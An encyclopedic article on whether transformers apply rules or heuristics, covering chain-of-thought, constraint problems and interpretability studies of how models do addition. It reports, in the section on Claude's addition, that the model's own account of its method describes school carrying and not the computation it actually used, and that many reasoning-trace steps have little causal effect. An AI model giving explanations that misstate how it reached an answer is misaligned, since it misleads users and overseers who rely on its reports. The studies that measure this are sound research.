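# Heuristic and rule-based reasoning in transformers, and the limits of chain-of-thought on constraint problems

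## What counts as a heuristic, a rule and a constraint

Transformer language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks that have exact rules, such as adding numbers, decoding simple ciphers, solving logic puzzles and drawing up timetables. A right answer does not show how the model reached it. The model may have applied the rule, or it may have combined learned regularities that usually give the right answer. The difference matters most on untested inputs, where the rule still works but the regularities may not.

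Since 2022, users and developers have also had models write out intermediate steps before answering, which often helps. Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about whether these steps amount to carrying out a rule and, separately, whether they make an answer meet every condition of a problem.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One of the two parts of each layer, attention, moves information between positions. For every token, it computes weights over the tokens up to that point and adds in a weighted mix of their vectors. In "36 + 59 =", attention can bring information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign.

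The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons multiplies the entries of the vector by its own learned weights, adds the results, and gives a strong output only when the sum is high enough. That output pushes the vector in a fixed direction. For example, one neuron might respond to numbers that end in 9 and make some answers more likely.

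After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The model adds that token to the input and repeats the process to produce the next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Every pass has the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Longer calculations have to be spread over several passes, with the written tokens carrying results from one pass to the next.

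Training adjusts such a network's weights to make the actual next token in a huge body of text more probable. Whatever the network does with "36 + 59 =" results from this training, since nobody programs addition into it.

### Rules, heuristics and three tests

A rule is a procedure that gives the right output for every input it covers, whatever the wording or the size of the numbers. Column addition with carrying is a rule. A heuristic is a learned shortcut that links a pattern in the input to likely outputs and is right often but not always. "A number near 40 plus a number near 60 comes to about 100" is a heuristic. (Programs that solve logic problems also use what computer scientists call heuristics, to choose which value to try next. Their answers are still exact, because the search around those choices is complete.)

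A model with enough heuristics can answer nearly every question in an ordinary test, so a high score does not show that it is applying a rule. Three other tests distinguish the two better. If a model is applying a rule, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded, its accuracy should hold on longer or rarer inputs, and its answer should change when a relevant condition changes.

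Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, ran early versions of the wording and length tests. They trained a transformer to judge statements true or false from short texts about invented worlds, with facts such as "Bob is big" and rules such as "Big people are rough". Each question took up to five rule applications to settle. A model trained on chains of up to three steps scored 97.6% on chains of five. A model trained on at most one step scored 12.3%, far below chance, probably because it treated every conclusion it couldn't reach as false and so got both the statement and its negation wrong. On worlds that crowd workers had rephrased in more natural English, accuracy was 66% without training on paraphrases and 98% with it. The results therefore depend heavily on the training data, and going from three steps to five is a short extrapolation.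 Clark and colleagues left open whether their model was reasoning.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test of changed conditions to pairs of everyday questions that differ in one fact. Someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away must drive it there, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. A model that recommends driving in both cases gets the car-washing question right, but its answer does not depend on where the car has to be. Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. Answering both questions correctly shows that a model's output tracks the condition, but does not show how the model computes it.

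In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test items slightly so that the right answer changed. They note that failing on the edited items can reveal that a model uses a shortcut, but passing cannot confirm that it uses none, since nobody can write out every nearby input.

Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, were pessimistic about how far behaviour can show whether a model contains a rule. They call a rule abstract if it refers to no particular input. "Map any input to itself" is abstract, while "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" is not, even for a system whose whole alphabet is *a* and *b*. Researchers often inferred that a model contains a rule because the rule describes a task and the model succeeds at it. This inference also requires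 that the model would fail without the rule, and evidence for that was missing.

Their own experiment shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. They trained T5, a Google transformer, to detect whether any letter occurs twice in a string. When tested on letters that were absent from the training, it scored 96% on strings with a repeat and 100% on strings without, as if it had learned an abstract rule. They then trained it again, using one set of letters for strings with repeats and another for strings without, and swapped the sets for the test. Accuracy fell to 8% and 10% because the model had relied on which letters appeared. Even when a tenth of the training examples broke the link between letters and answers, it reached only 30% and 10%.

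T5 did much better when it had to write out a copy or a reversal of the string. After the same kind of swap, and with no counterexamples in training, it got 75% of the copies and 72% of the reversals right. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the input and the growing output then serve as an external memory, with the transformer as the processor that reads and writes it. On that view, the rule may belong to the model and the text together, even if the network alone contains none. They left open whether the network itself contains a rule, and expected that settling this would require analyzing the algorithm inside it.

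### Constraint satisfaction problems

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ, a domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints. Each constraint specifies which combinations of values some of the variables may take together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint. Sudoku and many timetabling problems have this form.

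In a map-colouring problem with three regions, A, B and C, each bordering the other two, the variables are the regions' colours, each domain is red, green and blue, and the constraints are A ≠ B, B ≠ C and A ≠ C. Checking a proposed colouring takes three comparisons. Red, green, blue passes, but red, green, red fails because A and C are both red. To find a colouring, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments to search, of which six work. A sensible search skips most of the 27. After colouring A red, it removes red from the domains of B and C, and after it colours B green, only blue remains for C.

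Checking a three-colouring of a flat map with 50 regions takes at most 144 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours. There are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible assignments. Pruning greatly shortens the search on many maps, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works on every map.

Without blue, the small map has no solution. If A is red, B must be green, and C has no colour left. Starting with green fails the same way. If the border between A and C is also removed, red, green, red works, so a single border can change the answer. One valid assignment, called a witness, is enough to prove that a solution exists, and anyone can check it, but proving that none exists requires an argument that covers every assignment. A language model faces a further difficulty if it writes the colours in order and never goes back, because an early choice can leave a later region with no colour.

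### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model, by instruction or worked examples, to write intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer first states that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6. The best-known instruction, given in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), is "Let's think step by step."

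On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues tested two controls, one in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps and one in which it wrote the steps after the answer. In both, accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. For these models, extra tokens alone were not enough, and the steps had to come before the answer.

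A reasoning model writes such text without a special prompt because developers have trained it to. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems and the training algorithm makes the kind of text that led to success more probable. Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* The intermediate text, or trace, can run to many pages.

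Arguments about traces often run four claims together:

- The trace raises accuracy. Running the same questions with and without it tests this, and the 2022 results are good evidence for large models.
- The trace is valid, meaning that every step follows from the problem and earlier steps, and the steps lead to the answer. Someone has to check the steps. When Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had ended in correct answers, they found 48 sound and two that had arrived by coincidence.
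- The trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the computation that in fact produced the answer. Reading cannot settle this, since a correct derivation can accompany an answer that came about in some other way. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting steps. Weiyan Shi and co-authors found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps in several open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, as Quanta Magazine reports.
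- The trace secures every constraint. A model colouring the three-region map might write that A is red, that B borders A and so is green, and that C borders B and so may be red. The border between A and C never comes up, and the colouring is wrong.

If the problem has a solution, a fully valid trace would also ensure that the answer satisfies the constraints. But the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee a valid trace, and a reader who checks only the written steps can overlook a missing one.

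### Scoring constraints together and questions in pairs

Average scores hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its errors are independent. Its joint success, the chance that it meets all n constraints, is pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and eight constraints, joint success is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so a model that meets 90% of constraints on average fails the whole task more often than not. To raise joint success to 0.9, it would need p ≈ 0.987.

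The same arithmetic applies to steps in a derivation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the probability of a correct answer as (1 − ε)ᴺ for N steps that each fail with probability ε, assuming the answer is right exactly when every step is. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step derivation succeeds about 37% of the time. The formula doesn't apply to a model that goes back and corrects its errors.

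The product rule assumes that constraints fail independently, which is only roughly true. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on writing tasks and found only weak correlation between failures on different constraints. Yet with eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, while 0.407⁸ is below 0.1%. Pooling models can produce such a gap even if each model's failures are independent. If one model meets every constraint with probability 0.8 and another never meets any, their average is 0.4, but their average joint success on eight constraints is about 8%. The product rule should therefore be applied to one model and one kind of task at a time. Even then it can underestimate joint success. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found that with three constraints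 most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. By the product rule, a model at 41% would keep only about 17% of its rate (0.41²), and a model at 16% less than 3%. Failures may cluster in the same answers, leaving more answers with none. Task selection may also have raised joint success, since Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved, which could have removed the hardest combinations.

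Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be misleading in another way, because a model that always answers "yes, this map has a colouring" is right on half of a balanced test. Paired scoring gives credit only when a model is right on both of two nearly identical problems whose correct answers differ, like the two-colour maps with and without the border between A and C. Under this scoring, the model that always says yes gets zero, and a coin flip gets a quarter on average. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses this measure for logical formulas. In one of its examples, a model that is right on every solvable formula and on 60% of the unsolvable ones has an accuracy of 80% and a paired score of 60%. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues had already applied the same principle to groups of edited questions, giving credit only when a model answered the whole group correctly.

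### The dispute in 2026

In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles above a certain size, and called the models' apparent reasoning an "illusion of thinking". Reasoning models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

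Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong, that they came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. Running the same puzzles again can test that claim. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts the models' mathematical successes but disputes the explanation for them. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the trace makes a good continuation more likely but does not record a derivation. This would fit the models' progress in mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify answers and so provide a training signal.

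Much of the disagreement is over which of the four claims is at stake. A proof that mathematicians have checked is correct whether or not the trace behind it was faithful, so the unit distance result is weak evidence against Kambhampati's view of traces. It is strong evidence against reading the puzzle failures as a sign that these models cannot produce long, valid arguments. The puzzles test whether a model can carry out a known procedure correctly at every size, and one proof is no evidence of that. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants a system "to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whatever the process is called.

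## How language models add two numbers

Addition is a good task for the kind of internal analysis that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues thought necessary. The rule is known, answers are easy to check, and a model can answer a short sum in one forward pass, without writing out steps. Researchers disagree about how the model does this, with one account saying that it uses a large collection of shortcuts and another that it places numbers on circles and adds their angles.

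### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training in arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B, the main subject, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. The researchers kept the numbers and answers in that range, so the model had to produce each answer in one step. They used only problems that the model got right.

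The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter. They ran the model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored every component's output. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with the stored version. If the swap made 158 less probable or 38 more probable, the answer depended on that component. Most components had little effect. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network do most of the remaining computation there.

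To check that this circuit was nearly complete, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over many problems, which wipes out whatever is specific to the problem at hand. They then looked at the right answer's logit, the raw score that a token has before the model computes probabilities. If s is that logit divided by the highest logit of any token, their measure was

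(s with only the circuit − s with nothing) / (s with the full model − s with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every component gives its average output. The result was 0.96 on average over the four arithmetic operations. This is the sense in which the circuit explains 96% of the model's behaviour. The test covered only problems that the model solves, so the figure is no guide to its mistakes.

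Patching single neurons showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and checked which number tokens its output made more probable. Many neurons had patterns that a person can describe. Some responded when a number or the result was in a certain range, others when it left a certain remainder on division or when its digits fit a pattern. A program then compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems each candidate heuristic should cover, and accepted a match when the overlap passed 60%. It classified 91% of the top neurons.

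For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is highly active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second neuron does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers from 130 to 160. Each neuron also promotes many wrong answers, but 158 is the only number that all three promote. If each adds 2 to the logits it raises, 158 ends up 2 ahead of its closest rivals, such as 168 and 157, which makes it about seven times as probable as any one of them (e² ≈ 7.4). With hundreds of neurons, small contributions like these can add up to make one answer highly probable.

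Two experiments tested whether the model depends on these neurons. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on problems that didn't fit. The model still answered most problems correctly because other heuristics also raised the score of the right answer. In the second, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to a given problem and switched off neurons of those types. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from its training, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers examined. The heuristics developed gradually over training, and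 there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

It is less clear why the model still gets some problems wrong. In a comparison of 50 solved and 50 failed problems, the failed ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't seem to be the cause. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, either because some didn't fire when they should have or because their output supported other numbers. The difference was small, so it can only be part of the explanation.

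Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. The experiments support the claim about memorization well, since a table of memorized answers wouldn't break down by ranges and remainders. The claim that there is no robust algorithm depends on whether the heuristics are as unrelated as the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. The researchers chose the categories by looking at neurons one at a time, and they acknowledge that such categories may reflect human habits of description. Parts of a coordinated mechanism could look like separate heuristics if nobody checked how they work together.

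### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers made of 30 million "features", because individual neurons often have several unrelated functions. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers then calculated which features drove which others in producing the answer. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the real model, which they test by suppressing features in that model and observing its output. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

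The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

- A rough path handles size. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92.
- A precise path handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. This step works like an entry in a memorized addition table.

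Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92 (3 away, while 85 is 7 away), so the two paths together favour 95. The method has no separate carrying step because the rough estimate already includes what the last digits contribute to the tens. A correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 always determine the right sum. With a worse estimate, the method gives an answer that is wrong by ten or more.

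The intermediate features are mathematically necessary. Suppose a neuron adds one amount for the first number and another for the second, and fires when the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. The neuron therefore can't pick out sums of exactly 5 in one step, so the network first has to detect combinations of inputs, as the feature for endings in 6 and 9 does.

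The interventions were mostly consistent with the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disabled the last-digit path, left the rough path largely intact, and changed the answer to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would have given a last digit of 2, so the two-path account is incomplete.

The feature for endings in 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign nearby, where a memorized response to the string "36 + 59" would not be. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They also found the original feature active in a table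 of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation therefore describes a valid way to add the numbers, but it is not a faithful account of how the model added them.

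The gap follows from how models learn. When a training text contains a sum, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable, by whatever internal method works. When a text explains a sum, the algorithm makes the words of the explanation more probable, and people mostly write about carrying. Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives much the same account, saying that the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating human explanations but has to learn to do arithmetic without such hints. Models give unfaithful explanations on other tasks too. In this case, the explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce the answer.

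### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

The researchers took GPT-J's internal vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns. They found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as well as a component that grows roughly in a straight line with the number. With a longer period of 100 added, this gives the formula

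helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix that turns these nine quantities into a vector of the model's size. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share one point. Adding the straight-line component stretches a circle into a helix, like a coiled spring.

Addition is then a matter of adding angles, as when someone turns a clock hand forward. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from work on modular addition in toy transformers. For 36 + 59, it goes like this:

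| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The last row alone would be enough if the model could measure angles perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and 180° apart on the smallest circle, so these smaller circles can rule out the numbers next to the approximate answer that the largest one gives.

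In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark assign these steps to particular layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits for the answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with a helix fitted to the right one and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. In the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the model's own vector for the right number, 6.13 with a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions, and 3.09 with a polynomial. Nine numbers therefore capture most of what the model needs for addition. The helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on three of five other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication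 by 1.5, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

The main gap is in how the model performs the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the MLP layers receive the helices for a and b and produce the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the computation. They suspect that the layers use identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which involve products. They also found that the sum's helix had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they say the Clock may be one of several methods the same network uses.

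### Looking for the carry

Neither account includes the step children learn of carrying a 1 to the next column. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked for this step in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given piece of information from the vectors at each of the model's 32 layers. The probes could read the form of the expression, such as whether the larger number comes first, by about layer 14, even for four-digit numbers. They could read carries in three-digit sums almost perfectly by layer 19, and the individual digits of the result most clearly after layer 28. The right answer first became the model's top candidate between layers 23 and 31.

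Yan takes this sequence as evidence of a structured computation, but stresses that probes are correlational. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. The timing also gives little support to a column-by-column method, because the carries and the whole sum both became readable by about layer 19. If the model computed the carries first and then used them, we would expect them to become readable before the sum. A network that reached the sum another way would also contain enough information to work out where the carries fell.

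Ten-digit numbers make the carry harder to avoid. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, add three of them at a time. The model writes the result one digit at a time from the left, so it has to settle the carry into each column before it has written anything to the right of that column. Wen and colleagues define a quantity that they call the carry potential,

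Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

When the researchers mapped the model's internal vectors, those with the same column sum lay along a continuous path, ordered by Φ. The model seems to hold a graded estimate of the carry, which it then rounds down. The researchers hypothesize that this estimate equals Φ plus random noise. This predicts errors of exactly one, mostly where Φ is close to a whole number, which is where they found them. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, a column with Φ = 1.95 would receive a carry of 2 instead of 1 about 16% of the time, while a column with Φ = 1.5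 would almost never receive the wrong carry.

The rule for carrying has no such weaknesses. With ten-digit numbers, Φ can be as little as one billionth below a whole number, and the correct carry is still the next whole number down. An estimate with a fixed amount of noise will get some of these cases wrong, even if it is accurate on average. Probes could often recover the correct digit from the model's vectors even when the model wrote the wrong one, and Wen and colleagues used such internal signals to correct many of the errors.

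### One mechanism at two levels

The two accounts disagree partly over what "heuristic" means. Nikankin and colleagues apply the word to neurons, based on what each one responds to. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) instead defines heuristics and the correct rule by the structure of the task, regardless of what happens inside the network, and points out that one model may contain both heuristic and exact computation. By this definition, a network of crude neurons could still follow a rule if their outputs always combined into the right answer.

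It is still unclear whether the neurons work independently or as parts of something organized. The best evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At layer 18 the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this rather than going round a circle of twelve, even though it represents months in a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months produced February.

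For addition, layer 18's MLP relies mostly on just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only these 28 in the layer left it at 86%. Individually, they resemble the heuristics in the bag. One responds to sums of an even and an odd number, and others respond to every fifth or tenth value. But they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's output lies on the circle with the same period. Each neuron contributes an arrow on that circle, whose length depends on how active the neuron is, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum. For 18 + 4, the period-5 arrows together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

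Feucht and colleagues also found a possible source for the products that rotation requires. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two values, each computed from its input with separate weights. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one number to compute the first value and the other number to compute the second. In plain addition, all 28 use both numbers to compute both values, so the explanation fits less well.

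In this model, the two accounts largely describe the same thing. A neuron that fires for results with a certain remainder is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' classification, and it is also one component of an angle on one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. The two paths in Claude also fit this pattern, since one estimates the sum's rough size and the other computes its last digit exactly. But the match isn't complete, and shortcuts outside the circles probably still contribute. The 28 neurons sit in a single layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues counted 200 in each of 16 layers, and keeping only those 28 reduced accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers. Some features in Claude respond to sums that begin with 9 or with 95, which a few repeating cycles don't describe well.

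A mechanism that makes mistakes is not strictly a rule, even if it is organized. Llama3.1-8B gets 2% of two-digit sums wrong, and Yan measured 93% to 96% accuracy for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on four- to six-digit numbers. These models appear to carry out an approximate version of an algorithm, precise enough for most short sums. The measurements come from models released by 2025, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out the steps. They don't show how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 add, especially when those models write out the steps or run code.

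### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

The months and journal citation examples suggest that the adding mechanism isn't limited to one kind of prompt. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this directly in three Llama models, using the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format, especially in multiplication, where Llama-3-8B got 75% of products right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words. Either the model has separate shortcuts for each format, or it has a shared set that works better with some formats than with others.

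For each format, the researchers used patching to rank the neurons in the second half of the network. The top-ranked neurons overlapped most across formats, while lower-ranked ones were more format-specific. Keeping only the shared neurons in those MLP layers preserved nearly all of the correct answer's logit in addition and subtraction. Switching off the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

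Next, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right when they were written as code or as a word problem but wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit rather than from the use of different circuits.

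The experiment is better evidence for a shared circuit than for what causes the errors. In Llama-3-8B, the answer becomes readable at about layer 19, and the copied activations came from layer 16 onwards. By then, a successful run largely contains the answer, so copying its activations can deliver the answer without repairing the original fault. That fault may lie earlier, where the model identifies which numbers to combine and attention moves them to the last position. The shared neurons also don't behave identically across the three formats. On average, only 31% of them received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three, although the labels overlapped substantially.

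The results suggest that these heuristics don't depend on a question's wording or notation. The neurons respond to properties of numbers, such as ranges, remainders and digits, which are the same whether the numbers appear in an equation or a story. The wording still affects whether the right numbers reach the neurons in a usable form, so a model can give different answers to two versions of a question even though it uses the same mechanism to add in both.

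## Small transformers that learn an exact rule

Large language models learn addition as one of many skills that help them predict text, and the mechanism they learn is approximate. A small transformer trained on a single task can learn an exact rule. Some of these networks accept so few different inputs that researchers can check nearly all of them, and they are simple enough that researchers can trace the whole computation.

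### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, less 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For 60 + 70, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and eventually got the rest right too. Its average loss (the penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer) on the roughly 8,900 test questions was about 0.00000024, and a single mistake would have pushed that above 0.00007.

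The network uses the Clock method, and later work found a version of this method in large models. The network places each number on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × ka/113. Numbers that differ by 113 land on the same point, so the wrap-around is automatic.

To add two numbers, it multiplies the sines and cosines of their angles, using the identity for cos(A + B) that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in large models but could not isolate, and a similar one for the sine. In the small network, 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely follow products of this kind at a single frequency. The last step then gives each candidate answer c a score close to

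cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + cos(w₅(a + b − c)),

where w₁ to w₅ are the five frequencies multiplied by 2π/113. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the total is 5 (if all five frequencies count equally).

For the sum 60 + 70, the circle with frequency 14 places 60 at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is the angle of 17. This circle alone barely separates 17, which scores 1, from 25, which scores 0.998. But two of the other circles place 25 far from the target, so its total over all five is only 1.4. The neighbouring answers 16 and 18 each total about −2.

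Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions clearly worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output outside the algorithm had been increasing the loss.

### From memorizing to generalizing

By about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training questions), the same network had memorized the training answers. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

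Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the algorithm before the test results jumped. At successive points in training, they removed those frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training questions. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a network that only memorizes. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it raised the loss more and more, which means that the network was already moving from memorization to the circle-based algorithm while its test results stayed flat. The test results jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers.

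Much of the pressure to generalize came from weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. Memorizing thousands of answers takes larger weights than learning one algorithm for all of them. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the network did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a later account in which grokking is a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing after further training on too few examples.

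According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers trained on modular addition learn either the Clock or another method on the same circles, nicknamed Pizza. The rule is exact only for the network's 113 numbers. Each number has its own token, and nothing the network learned would extend to a 114th.

### One circuit for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to read a list of assignments and then compute a sum modulo 59. Given "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", it has to look up b and answer 36. They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from the training data in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 after c = 1 was missing too. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum during training. The transformer got 99.4% of the withheld pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions.

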